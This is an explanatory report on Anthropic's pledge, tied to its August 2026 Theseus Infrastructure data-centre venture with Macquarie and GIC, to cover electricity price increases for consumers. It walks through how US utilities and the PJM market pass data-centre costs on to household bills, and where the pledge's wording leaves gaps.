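# Anthropic's promise to cover electricity price increases from Theseus Infrastructure data centres

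## The Theseus venture and how American households pay for electricity

Theseus Infrastructure will develop and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. Anthropic announced the venture on 10 August 2026 with two investors: Macquarie Asset Management, the fund-management arm of the Australian financial group Macquarie, and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. In the joint press release (Macquarie, 2026), Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that consumers might otherwise face because of the Theseus sites. The promise applies only to those increases, not to households' whole bills.

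The promise responds to the amount of power that AI now needs. It refers to Anthropic's February 2026 statement of commitments, *Covering electricity price increases*, which forecasts that training a single leading model will soon take gigawatts of power and that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity over the next several years. A data centre drawing one gigawatt (a billion watts) around the clock would use about as much electricity as 800,000 average American homes.

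### Who owns the buildings and who rents them

Funds run by Macquarie Asset Management will own Theseus jointly with GIC. The two investors will also supply most of the equity for each project, which is the money owners put in themselves rather than borrow. The partners did not say where the rest will come from, and the release's phrase "the majority of the equity" leaves room for a minority contribution from Anthropic or somebody else. Some coverage went further than the partners did. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, wrote that Anthropic would not fund the buildings at all, and Chief Investment Officer's *Anthropic, GIC, Macquarie Team Up on Data Center Development* also described the investors as funding the venture.

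Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant" at each site. The term comes from shopping centres, where a developer signs up a large store before building and shows the lease to a bank as evidence that rent will come in. The industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) makes the same comparison for Anthropic's leases in general in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, explaining that the developer borrows against the tenant's promise to pay and the building stays off the tenant's balance sheet. The partners mentioned no other tenants for Theseus and described each facility as purpose-built for Anthropic, so Anthropic may be the only tenant, though the term "anchor" does not rule out others.

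A large AI campus absorbs capital for years before its first servers earn anything, as Dina points out, and some investors specialise in waiting in exchange for steady contracted income. Renting lets Anthropic get the capacity without tying up its own money for that long. It was already renting before Theseus. According to Global Data Center Hub, which drew on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its planned public share sale, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from about $50.2 billion six months earlier. In the prospectus, Anthropic described its strategy as securing data-centre space early and putting off the larger spending on chips. It said it was moving quickly because customers want more computing than it can supply and it has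 underestimated its needs in the past. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts the signed data-centre leasing deals at $530 billion and attributes the hurry to profit, since every server Anthropic can switch on sooner could be very profitable.

Anthropic also has a competitive motive. It buys much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell rival AI products and could put their own needs first when capacity is short. Theseus fits the pattern of Anthropic Direct, the company's response to this risk. Under that programme, outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases what it needs from them (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

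Anthropic promised to cover electricity price increases, but the release contains no matching commitment from Theseus, Macquarie or GIC. The partners also did not say whether the landlord or the tenant will hold the account with the local utility.

The announcement named no sites and gave no generating or computing capacity, planned spending or dates. On location and timing, it said only that there would be "an initial focus on the United States" and that leases would be "long-term". Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, noted the same day that the companies had disclosed nothing about cost or size. A search on 6 December 2026 found no Theseus site named since the announcement.

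Several other Anthropic projects are easy to mistake for Theseus sites. Nine months before Theseus existed, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York with a different partner, the developer Fluidstack. In September 2026, Anthropic's Australian subsidiary agreed to lease the first stage of a planned 1.44-gigawatt campus in Queensland. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) lists Macquarie Capital in the consortium behind that campus, but the asset manager that co-owns Theseus is a separate arm of Macquarie.

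The missing locations matter because no single system sets American electricity prices. A new data centre's effect on a household's bill depends heavily on which state it is in and which grid it draws from.

### The parts of an electricity bill

An American household pays for electricity mainly by the kilowatt-hour, the energy that a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. The price combines four main costs, which different bodies control.

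| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and the other costs of generating each kilowatt-hour | A wholesale market in some regions; elsewhere the state commission, which reviews the utility's own costs |
| Capacity | Keeping enough power plants available for the hours of highest demand | An auction or contracts in market regions; elsewhere the state commission, as part of the cost of the utility's plants |
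| Transmission | High-voltage lines that carry power over long distances | Mostly the federal regulator, with regional grid operators dividing shared costs among utilities |
| Local distribution | Poles, wires, substations and meters in the neighbourhood | The state commission, or a local board for public and co-operative utilities |

Besides these four parts, bills usually include taxes, a fixed monthly charge and the cost of state programmes such as help for poor households. Few bills show the four parts separately. Many have one line for "supply", which covers energy and capacity, and another for "delivery", which covers the wires. Others show a single combined rate.

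The utility is the company that owns the local wires and sends the bill. In most places it has a legal monopoly, since two sets of poles on the same street would be wasteful, and in return it accepts regulation of its prices. A state body, usually called a public utility commission or public service commission, regulates investor-owned utilities. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in about ten. City-owned utilities and customer-owned co-operatives, which serve roughly a quarter of American customers, mostly set their own rates through a city council or an elected board.

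A commission sets rates in a proceeding called a rate case. It begins by working out how much money the utility may collect in a year:

*allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × value of the utility's investments)*

The utility's owners make their profit from the last term. A utility earns a return on what it builds, and customers pay for a new substation over decades, in instalments that include that return. In a hypothetical case, a utility has $10 billion invested, the commission allows a 7 per cent return, and other costs come to $1.3 billion a year. The utility may then collect $2 billion a year.

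The commission then divides the allowed revenue among rate classes, which are groups of customers that use electricity in similar ways and pay under the same schedule of prices. The usual classes are residential, small commercial and large industrial. The commission estimates how much of the cost each class causes, based on its share of demand in the busiest hours, its share of total energy use and its number of customers. If households in the example pay half of the $2 billion and use 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

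Dividing costs among customer classes is partly a matter of judgement. Engineers can measure how much power a class draws at the peak, but they can't measure how much of a shared power line to attribute to it. Two reasonable methods can give households noticeably different shares of the same costs, so lawyers for factories, shops and consumers fight over which method to use. A data centre would traditionally go into the large industrial class, although some commissions have created separate classes or special contract terms for very large users, known as large-load tariffs.

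### States with utility-owned plants and states that buy from a market

Until the 1990s nearly every private American utility generated, transmitted and delivered power. Much of the country still works that way. In Georgia or Florida the dominant utilities own most of the power plants that serve their customers, and the commission sets one overall price that covers plants and wires. When demand grows, the utility proposes a new plant, and if the commission decides customers need it, the cost goes into the formula above. Utilities generally charge customers what the fuel costs, without a markup, and adjust the charge periodically.

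Other states broke up this arrangement. In Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, Ohio, Illinois, New York, most of New England and most of Texas, the utilities sold their power plants or moved them into separate companies, and now mainly deliver electricity that others generate. Households there can choose a retail supplier, and in most of these states the utility buys a default supply for those who do not. Either way, the price of supply follows the wholesale market. The state commission can supervise how the utility buys power but cannot set what generators charge.

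Regional grid operators run those wholesale markets. The seven operators in the United States cover about two-thirds of the country's electricity use and own neither power plants nor power lines. They balance supply and demand from minute to minute, plan new transmission and hold the auctions in which generators sell power. In the main energy auction, generators offer power at a price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. Every accepted generator receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer, though prices differ between places when full power lines keep cheaper electricity from getting through. Some operators hold a second auction for capacity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees these markets and interstate transmission charges. Most of Texas is an exception because its grid is largely separate from the rest of the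 country's and state regulators oversee it.

The two systems overlap. Virginia and West Virginia have utilities that own power plants and recover the cost through state-approved rates, but those utilities also belong to PJM, the largest regional grid operator. They sell their plants' output into PJM's market and buy back what their customers need.

### How a data centre in one county reaches bills in other states

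PJM's territory covers all or part of thirteen states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and Washington, D.C. It includes Loudoun County in northern Virginia, which has one of the densest clusters of data centres in the world. A new data centre there adds to demand in the same auction that covers households in New Jersey.

In a hypothetical hour, the whole region is using 100,000 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt), and the most expensive plant running offers power at $40 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then adds 1,000 megawatts of demand, so the operator has to call on a plant offering power at $41. The price rises by a dollar for everyone buying in that auction. The extra dollar costs the data centre $1,000 for the hour and all the other buyers together $100,000. Those other buyers may be anywhere in the region if the power lines have spare capacity.

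Utilities and retail suppliers buy much of their power in advance, so a higher wholesale price reaches household bills over months or years. It also affects some households more than others. A Virginia utility that owns power plants pays the higher price on the power it buys but also receives it on the power it sells, which reduces the effect on its customers. A New Jersey utility with no plants has no such income to offset the increase. A data centre can therefore raise supply costs more for a household two states away than for one nearby.

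Transmission costs can also cross state lines. PJM spreads part of the cost of its largest new power lines over all the utilities in its territory, on the reasoning that a stronger grid helps everyone on it. A line needed for one cluster of data centres can therefore slightly raise delivery charges in states that have none of them. The cost of substations and smaller local lines mostly falls on customers of the utility that built them.

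In Georgia, which has no regional market of this kind, a similar data centre would affect bills mainly through the utility's own spending on plants and wires. Most of the effect would stay with that utility's customers, and one commission would decide how to divide it among them. No single body has that power in PJM. For a data centre in Virginia, the county approves the building and the state's commission sets the local utility's rates. New Jersey residents may pay part of the cost, but their regulators can neither refuse the data centre nor make its owner pay the increase in the market price.

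## What Anthropic promised

Where regulators cannot make a data centre pay for the price increases it causes, the company that uses it can still offer to pay. Anthropic made such an offer for Theseus sites in one sentence of the August press release. In Macquarie's version, Anthropic will "cover electricity price increases that consumers otherwise may face from these sites". Anthropic described this as "in line with commitments it announced earlier this year", meaning the four commitments it had published on 11 February.

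The promise covers only data centres that Theseus develops ("these sites") and only price increases that those data centres cause ("from"), so it excludes a rise due to storm damage or a cold winter. The word "may" allows for a site that causes no increase. Anthropic did not define "consumers". The word suggests households, but in the electricity business it can also mean shops, schools and factories. In February Anthropic used it interchangeably with "ratepayers", which includes anyone who pays a utility for electricity.

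### The increase, not the bill

Suppose a household's monthly bill rises from $150 to $160, with $5 of the increase due to storm repairs, $3 to higher gas prices and $2 to a new Theseus site. Under the August promise, Anthropic owes $2 a month for that household, which still pays the other $158. The data centre's own electricity bill is separate, and would be about $36 million a month if the site draws one gigawatt at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Whoever holds the utility account must pay that bill regardless of the promise.

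Some press reports have confused these sums. In *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, Plautz (2026) wrote for E&E News that Anthropic would cover the full cost of the electricity its data centres use. That would be a weaker promise than the real one, because a data centre can pay its own bill in full and still push up the price for everyone else. Further down, Plautz correctly described the plan to pay for grid upgrades. In August, The Next Web's summary of Dina's article said that Anthropic "covers the local electricity bill". If that means residents' bills, it overstates the promise eighty-fold in the example above. It also limits the promise to the area around the site, which the release does not do. Other outlets kept to the original wording, including the Australian trade publication Financial Standard in *MAM, GIC partner to deliver Anthropic data centres at scale*.

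In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told NBC News that the costs of AI models should fall on Anthropic and not on citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction*. He stated this principle without exceptions, but the commitments Anthropic published the same day cover particular costs on particular terms. OpenAI and Microsoft had already made similar pledges, as NBC News noted, and politicians of both parties were pressing AI companies about power prices.

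### The four February commitments

Anthropic began the February statement by saying that a data centre can raise other people's electricity prices by requiring new grid equipment or by adding demand that tightens the market. The commitments deal with both, as well as with peak demand and the communities near the sites.

| Subject | What Anthropic undertook | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | To pay for all the upgrades needed to connect its data centres | Firm: "will pay for 100%" |
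| New power and price effects | To add generation that matches its data centres' needs and, where that generation is not online, to estimate and cover demand-driven price effects | Adding generation is an aim: "will work to". Covering price effects depends on work with utilities and experts |
| Peak demand | To invest in curtailment systems and in tools that make better use of the grid | A description of current spending, with no target |
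| Communities | To address environmental effects, use water-efficient cooling and work with local leaders | General intentions, alongside a forecast of jobs |

Anthropic specified what percentage of grid upgrade costs it would pay and said it would pay through higher monthly electricity charges. The commitment includes the share that a utility would normally pass on to other customers, but it covers only upgrades "needed to interconnect" the data centres. That clearly includes a new substation at the site, but may not include a high-voltage line that the region needs three years later, partly because of the data centre.

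Anthropic promised only to try to add new power generation. It set no date and did not say how near the new plants must be or what fuel they may burn, so gas qualifies as readily as solar. Global Data Center Hub found in the October prospectus that some planned facilities will rely on gas-fired generation on site, with Anthropic bearing the fuel cost. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) rightly kept that cost separate from the pledge to consumers, since it is part of what Anthropic pays for its own electricity. ARY News' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* described a stricter aim, reporting that Anthropic would add generation rather than buy credits or contract for existing capacity. The published statement uses the term "net-new" but does not explicitly rule out either practice.

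The sentence about price effects is the hardest to interpret. Where new generation is not online, Anthropic will "work with utilities and external experts to estimate and cover demand-driven price effects". Read strictly, this is another promise to work towards something. But the statement opens by saying without qualification that Anthropic "will cover" the increases consumers face, and the August sentence is equally unqualified. SiliconANGLE (2026) took the commitment to apply only in places where Anthropic cannot generate enough new energy. If so, Anthropic owes nothing for market effects once it has matched a site's demand with new plants. On a broader reading, it would still owe any remaining increase, for instance if a congested power line separated the new plant from the site.

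The August sentence favours the broader reading because it has no exception for sites with matching generation, but its reference to the February commitments leaves the narrower reading possible. The choice between them may matter little in a site's early years. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors in November that power plants and grid connections can take years to build, so a data centre could well open before its matching generation does. Anthropic had not revised the passage by 30 October, when its website still had the words Willison quoted in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, a blog post of 12 February.

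The remaining commitments hardly affect what Anthropic would owe. Anthropic said it was investing in systems that cut its data centres' power use in peak hours, but did not say by how much or how often. The Decoder reported that Anthropic would cap consumption at those times, which goes further than Anthropic's statement. Anthropic's forecast of hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands of construction jobs referred to projects already under way.

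### New data centres and existing ones

The February commitments apply "directly" where Anthropic works with partners to develop data centres for training and running its models. Where it leases capacity in existing data centres, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices.

The distinction has a practical justification. A company that commissions a site can negotiate grid and power terms before construction starts, whereas a tenant in a finished building arrives after the landlord has signed with the utility, and may share the connection with other tenants. The economic justification is weaker, because a thousand megawatts of extra demand raises the market price by the same amount whether the servers are in a new building or a previously empty one.

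The Theseus sites are among the data centres that Anthropic covers directly, because they will be new. Anthropic will develop the sites with partners and also lease them, but the February distinction depends on whether a data centre already exists, regardless of who owns it. The August promise also explicitly names the Theseus sites.

The Fluidstack sites in Texas and New York belong in the same group. Anthropic described them as custom-built and expected them to come online during 2026.

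Anthropic's promise to cover price increases does not extend to Colossus, a data centre that it rents from SpaceX, because SpaceX's AI division was running the complex before Anthropic became a customer. For the people living nearby, the February statement contains only the "exploring". PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the rental deal at more than 300 megawatts and $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either party can end it on 90 days' notice.

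Other deals are harder to classify. Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency-mining company, agreed in August to lease Anthropic 191 megawatts for 20 years, according to ServerNews' *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic* (2026). Whether the site counts as an existing data centre depends on how much Riot has to build, and Riot may already have a grid connection that the new servers can use.

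Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, compiled in June before the prospectus came out, lists a commitment to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity, roughly ten times that of the SpaceX and Riot deals together. Amazon will presumably have to build some of it. The February statement has no category for new data centres that Anthropic isn't developing with a partner for itself. Augment also describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. How the statement applies to those would depend on who developed each building, and for whom.

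Anthropic has so far relied largely on data centres that other companies built (Worland, 2026, *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*), so its direct commitments began with a small part of its computing. That share should grow as Anthropic moves to dedicated sites. By June it had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for American data centres that it would lease and operate itself, according to the San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. But a promise about Theseus covers only one group of sites in a much larger build-out.

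### Testing the wording on hard cases

**A second tenant.** Suppose a Theseus campus draws 1,000 megawatts, of which Anthropic uses 800 and another company uses 200. The August promise covers increases "from these sites", which, read literally, includes the other company's demand. The February statement covers data centres that handle Anthropic's "own workloads", which suggests Anthropic would pay only for its 800 megawatts. The August wording should prevail because it is more specific to Theseus, but Anthropic could reasonably object to paying for a competitor's electricity use. The difference is unlikely to matter while Anthropic is the only tenant, but it would matter if Anthropic sublet space it no longer needed.

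The August promise has no geographical limit, and the partners announced only an "initial focus" on the United States, so read literally, the promise would cover a later Theseus site in Canada. But the context suggests that it was meant for American households. In its February commitments, Anthropic said it wanted to protect "American ratepayers", and the federal policies it supported were American. EconoTimes, reporting on the amended prospectus of November, also described the pledge as one to US consumers.

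**An early departure.** A utility might spend $200 million on upgrades for a site and recover the money in equal parts over 20 years, leaving aside its return. If Anthropic left after eight years, $120 million would still be outstanding. The promise to cover "100% of the grid upgrades" implies that Anthropic would owe the remainder, but it said it would pay through its monthly electricity charges, which stop when a customer closes its account. A new tenant, Theseus or the utility's other customers would then have to pay, so the length of Anthropic's lease matters to ratepayers. Senator Warren's office (2026) warned in January, about the technology industry in general, that a separate rate class for data centres would not by itself protect residents if a company abandoned its site.

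**Price increases in other states.** Neither text limits the promise to the site's neighbours. If a Theseus site in Virginia raises the price of power in New Jersey, households in both states face an increase "from" that site. In the earlier example of a shared market, 1,000 megawatts of new demand cost all other buyers $100,000 an hour. If the local utility's customers used a tenth of the region's power, a scheme confined to them would repay $10,000 of that and leave everyone else to pay the other $90,000. Anthropic said it would work with "utilities" on its estimates, but did not say whether that meant only the one that serves the site or all those whose customers pay more.

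### The terms Anthropic left open

Anthropic restated the commitment in its October prospectus. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company told investors that it had publicly committed to cover price increases caused by its data centres, including the cost of the grid infrastructure needed to deliver their power. That wording again covers Anthropic's data centres in general, without the February distinction between new sites and leased capacity, but a one-line summary for investors is poor evidence that Anthropic meant to drop the distinction. Heatmap's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that the business may face more scrutiny from local communities, which is a reason to expect close attention to the commitment's details.

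Neither the August promise nor the February statement gives a method for calculating the increase. Anthropic would have to compare what consumers paid with what they would have paid without the data centre, and two competent experts could estimate the second amount differently. Neither text includes a way to settle such a disagreement.

Anthropic also set no start or end date for the promise. A utility may begin spending on a site, and charging customers for it, well before the first server runs, and customers may keep paying for the equipment for decades. An obligation that began when the site opened and ended with the lease would miss any costs charged before or after that period.

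It is just as unclear who would receive the money. Anthropic could pay a utility, which would then credit its customers' bills, or it could pay into a fund or pay households directly. The choice could determine whether a family that moved house after two years of higher prices gets a full refund or nothing.

The payments have no cap, which favours ratepayers because Anthropic cannot cite a spending limit if the increase is large. But the amount depends on an estimate of the increase, and a low estimate would limit the payments as effectively as a cap. Anthropic said that "external experts" would help to produce the estimate, but did not say who would choose them, whether they would publish their figures or who would check that the money had reached consumers.

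## Paying for new power lines and substations

Anthropic promised to cover two kinds of price increase, and the cost of new grid equipment is the easier one to measure. A utility knows what it spent on a substation, but nobody can observe what electricity would have cost without the data centre. Households can still end up paying for the substation, because American utilities normally spread the cost of the grid over everyone who uses it.

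### From a connection request to a household bill

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection, stating the site's location, how much power it will draw and from what date. The utility's engineers model the grid with the new demand and list what they would have to build or strengthen to keep every line within its limits. Until recently the list was usually short. *Connection Costs*, a September 2025 brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says the typical new data centre used to draw less than 10 megawatts and connect much as any other business would. Sites of 100 to 400 megawatts are now widespread. They connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, often through a substation that the utility builds for that one customer.

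In the PJM region, the utility presents its design at a monthly meeting of a PJM advisory committee. Other parties can comment, but the utility does not need PJM's approval for this kind of local project. It then pays for construction with money from shareholders and lenders. Once the equipment is in service, its cost is added to the "value of the utility's investments" in the formula for allowed revenue, which the industry calls the rate base. Customers then begin to repay that cost plus a return.

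Two regulators handle this last step. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets how much a utility may collect for transmission. The state commission must let the utility pass that sum on, and decides only how to divide it among households, shops and factories. By then the cost of connecting one data centre is part of a single total for the utility's transmission system, so the state commission generally cannot tell which customer caused that cost.

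This outcome conflicts with cost causation, the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a study from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, describes it as a guiding rule of American rate-setting, though regulators apply it to classes of similar customers more than to individuals. A house at the end of a long rural road costs more to serve than a flat in town, but both usually pay the same rate. This averaging does little harm when each customer is small, but it works badly when one customer needs a $100 million connection.

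### Equipment for one site and equipment for a whole region

Under a contract that FERC approved in December 2024 for AES, a utility in Ohio, the data centre pays immediately for the new equipment that links it to the existing network. AES puts the cost of strengthening the existing network into the transmission rates that all customers pay, and a separate state tariff is supposed to recover that money from the data centre over time. Martin and Peskoe understand this arrangement to be fairly common. Ohio's consumer advocate objected that the wording meant to protect other customers was ambiguous, but FERC considered this premature.

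The cost of regional lines is spread much more widely. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing the closure of power plants and rapid data-centre growth, mostly in Virginia. It divided half the cost among utilities according to their share of the region's demand, and the other half according to a computer simulation of which utilities would benefit. Virginia's utilities were assigned about half the total and Maryland's about a tenth. Martin and Peskoe found that Maryland's three investor-owned utilities assign an average of 66 per cent of transmission costs to households. At that rate, households would pay roughly $330 million of Maryland's share, excluding the utilities' return on investment.

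PJM shares these costs because a stronger grid benefits everyone who uses it. But PJM adopted this method for lines that mainly served the public, and Martin and Peskoe argue that it fits poorly when a few very large customers create the need for new lines.

How much of this Anthropic has promised to pay depends on what counts as an upgrade "needed to interconnect" a site.

| Equipment | Who usually pays in the PJM region | Whether Anthropic's wording covers it |
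|---|---|---|
| A line and substation built only for the site | Mostly all customers of the local utility | Yes |
| Strengthening of nearby lines before the site can run at full power | All customers of the local utility, unless a special tariff applies | Probably |
| A regional line built for growth at many sites | Customers of many utilities | Unclear |

The promise probably covers strengthening nearby lines, because Anthropic said it would pay the shares of connection costs "that would otherwise be passed onto consumers", and utilities commonly pass on the cost of this work. Anthropic also named transmission lines and substations as equipment that a new connection can require.

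The cost of a regional line is harder to assign to a single site. Suppose PJM plans $5 billion of lines to serve 10,000 megawatts of new data centres, of which a Theseus site accounts for 1,000. A proportional share would be $500 million. But an engineer might well conclude that the Theseus site could connect without the new lines, and on that test Anthropic would owe nothing. Every other developer could say the same of its own site, even though the sites together need the $5 billion of lines.

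Anthropic's general, one-sentence promise in August to cover price increases fills this gap, because a higher transmission charge is a price increase. The February commitment on demand-driven price effects concerns the price of power, not the charge for carrying it. A household in Maryland would therefore have a better claim under the August promise than under the more detailed commitment on grid upgrades.

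FERC is reconsidering who should pay for grid upgrades. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (June 2026) made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules appear unjust, partly because PJM has no standard agreement for recovering the cost of network upgrades from customers of 50 megawatts or more. The order and five similar ones to other grid operators did not change any rates or rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC had not addressed how upgrade costs are divided (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC also said that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, so a Theseus site that signed early could remain under the old rules, leaving its neighbours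 more dependent on Anthropic's promise.

### The evidence that other customers are paying

The Union of Concerned Scientists tried to measure the connection costs that utilities had spread across all customers. It reviewed the local projects that utilities had presented to PJM's advisory committee and selected those meant only to connect data centres. It then checked whether the utilities had collected the cost from the data centres or recorded it separately from other transmission costs.

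It found 130 projects in seven states for 2024, costing $4.36 billion in total. Virginia had 60 of them, at almost $2 billion, Ohio had 37, at $1.3 billion, and New Jersey had eight, at $14.5 million. Utilities described six of the 130 as paid for by the customer. All customers share the cost of the other 124.

The total overstates what households have lost so far. Customers will repay the cost of building the equipment over decades, but the brief describes $5 billion of projects from 2022 to 2024 as having already cost consumers that much. The brief also does not subtract the transmission charges that data centres will pay through their own bills, which could be substantial where a data centre becomes one of the utility's largest customers. The project count is stronger evidence of how utilities allocate costs. For 95 per cent of the projects, they had not assigned the connection cost to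 the customer who caused it.

Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 state proceedings on data-centre rates. Forty of these were about special contracts, which are deals between a utility and one large customer. A special contract harms other customers if the price is below the cost of service, because the utility will try to recover the shortfall from them in its next rate case. State commissions frequently approved these contracts in a short order with little analysis. Few outside parties took part in the proceedings, and commissions routinely agreed to keep the terms confidential.

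Because the contracts are secret, Martin and Peskoe did not calculate how much money had moved from households to data centres, and they acknowledge that a data centre could in theory be overpaying. They consider this unlikely, since a utility competing for a customer has a motive to offer a low price. Their clearest evidence that a utility intended to shift costs comes from a lawsuit unrelated to data centres. Internal documents showed that Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities, gave a big customer a $325 million discount and planned to charge its other ratepayers for it.

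They also give an example in which the cost is easy to trace. In July 2024 Virginia's largest utility sought permission for a $23 million project to serve a new data centre. The state commission's staff concluded that without the data centre's request the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time". The utility planned to recover the cost through its ordinary transmission charges, and households pay about half of those.

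### When a large customer lowers other people's bills

Utilities and data-centre companies reply that a big new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Most of the cost of a grid is fixed: a line costs about the same to own whether it is half full or nearly full. If another customer helps to pay for it, each existing customer needs to pay less. The result depends on a simple difference:

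*change in what other customers pay = added yearly cost of serving the data centre − what the data centre pays*

A hypothetical utility spends $1 billion a year on its wires, and its customers use 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so they pay an average of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for delivery. A new data centre pays $200 million a year towards the wires. If serving it adds $100 million a year to the utility's costs, the other customers' total falls to $900 million, or 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If serving it adds $300 million, their total rises to $1.1 billion, or 5.5 cents.

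The argument is therefore strongest where the grid has spare capacity, which many utilities had after two decades in which demand hardly grew. It weakens as utilities use up that capacity and have to build more, or if they offer discounts to attract the customer. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) recall that in 2025 data-centre advocates were still predicting lower rates. By July 2026, they write, most people involved agreed that other customers' rates would probably rise unless regulators acted.

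Even when a data centre pays more than it costs to serve, household bills may not fall. The Pennsylvania utility Duquesne Light told its state commission that revenue from data centres reduces rates only for the largest class of customers. But the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that other customers also share the cost of connecting data centres.

Anthropic's payments could run into the same problem. If it pays an extra $10 million a year for a substation and the commission credits that money to large industrial customers, a household still pays its share of the substation. FERC touched on this problem in June when it told PJM to consider a way to credit large customers' payments against the sum that transmission owners collect. To keep its promise for households, Anthropic would need to check where its money goes after the utility receives it.

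A data centre can also reduce its own share of the grid's fixed costs. Suppose a region divides $1 billion a year of transmission costs according to demand in the busiest hour, when customers together draw 20,000 megawatts. A data centre drawing 1,000 megawatts owes 5 per cent, or $50 million. If it runs its own generators during that hour and takes only 200 megawatts from the grid, its share drops to about $10 million and everyone else pays about $40 million more. Anthropic's investment in cutting its peak use could raise other customers' bills in this way if the utility had already built for its full demand. If the utility knew about the cut in advance and built less, everybody could save.

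### When the user leaves before the equipment is paid off

A utility that builds grid equipment or power plants for a data centre risks a stranded cost, which is spending that must still be paid for after the customer leaves or uses less power than expected. The clearest protection is for the customer to pay in advance. If the customer gives the utility $200 million before construction, that sum never enters the rate base, and other customers don't have to cover it if the site closes.

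Anthropic plans to pay through monthly charges, which suits both the company and the utility. Anthropic avoids tying up cash, which is also one of its reasons for renting buildings, and the utility can earn a return on the equipment, which it could not do if the customer had prepaid. Until the full cost is paid, other ratepayers risk having to cover the remainder.

In the earlier example of a $200 million upgrade repaid over 20 years, a user who left after eight years would leave $120 million unpaid. With a 7 per cent return for the utility on the outstanding balance, the other customers would owe about $175 million over the remaining 12 years, including $18.4 million in the first. If the utility had 500,000 customers who shared the cost equally, each monthly bill would rise by about $3 in that first year.

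The loss would be smaller if another company took over the site, or if the utility could use the substation to serve other customers. Some states also require very large users to keep paying a minimum amount for a set number of years. While data-centre space is scarce, a building with a working grid connection should be easy to let. The danger is greatest in a slump, when several tenants might leave at once and few companies would be looking for space.

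Some data centres may never open. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data-centre capacity announced for 2026 might not materialise. Anthropic has chosen to pay through increases to its monthly bills, which would collect nothing from a cancelled site because it would have no bill. The AES contract in Ohio requires the data centre to pay for the upgrades if it never starts operating. In October 2026 the US Energy Department urged PJM to track delayed, reduced and cancelled projects, so that the cost of new generation falls on the customers responsible (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

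If a utility builds regional lines for data centres that never arrive, other utilities' customers can end up paying part of the cost. When American Electric Power proposed long contracts for data centres in Ohio, neighbouring utilities objected that the contracts would not protect them. PJM allocates part of the cost of regional lines by each utility's share of demand. American Electric Power's share would rise if the data centres arrived, but otherwise it would stay much the same and the neighbours would help to pay for unneeded lines.

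### Whether Theseus or Anthropic would owe the money

The utility would first seek payment from whoever signed the contract for electricity service, and the partners have not said who that will be. Anthropic's reference to "our monthly electricity charges" suggests that it expects to be the customer. But Forlini reported that partners secure the power under Anthropic Direct, so Theseus could be the utility's customer and Anthropic a tenant that reimburses it.

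If Anthropic holds the account, the utility can claim the $120 million from Anthropic, provided the service contract includes an exit payment. If Theseus holds the account, the utility would have to claim from Theseus or the company it sets up to own that site. Theseus made no promise to consumers, so it would owe only what its contract with the utility required, and it could recover the money from Anthropic only if the lease allowed it. Anthropic's public promise would still apply to the resulting price increase, but ratepayers might have no contract that lets them claim the money.

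FERC's proposed cost recovery agreement would not automatically solve this, because the parties would be PJM, the owner of the transmission lines and the customer taking transmission service on the data centre's behalf. That customer may be a utility, in which case neither Theseus nor Anthropic would have signed. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports that FERC commissioner Judy Chang cautioned that individually negotiated agreements may not be enough to protect other customers.

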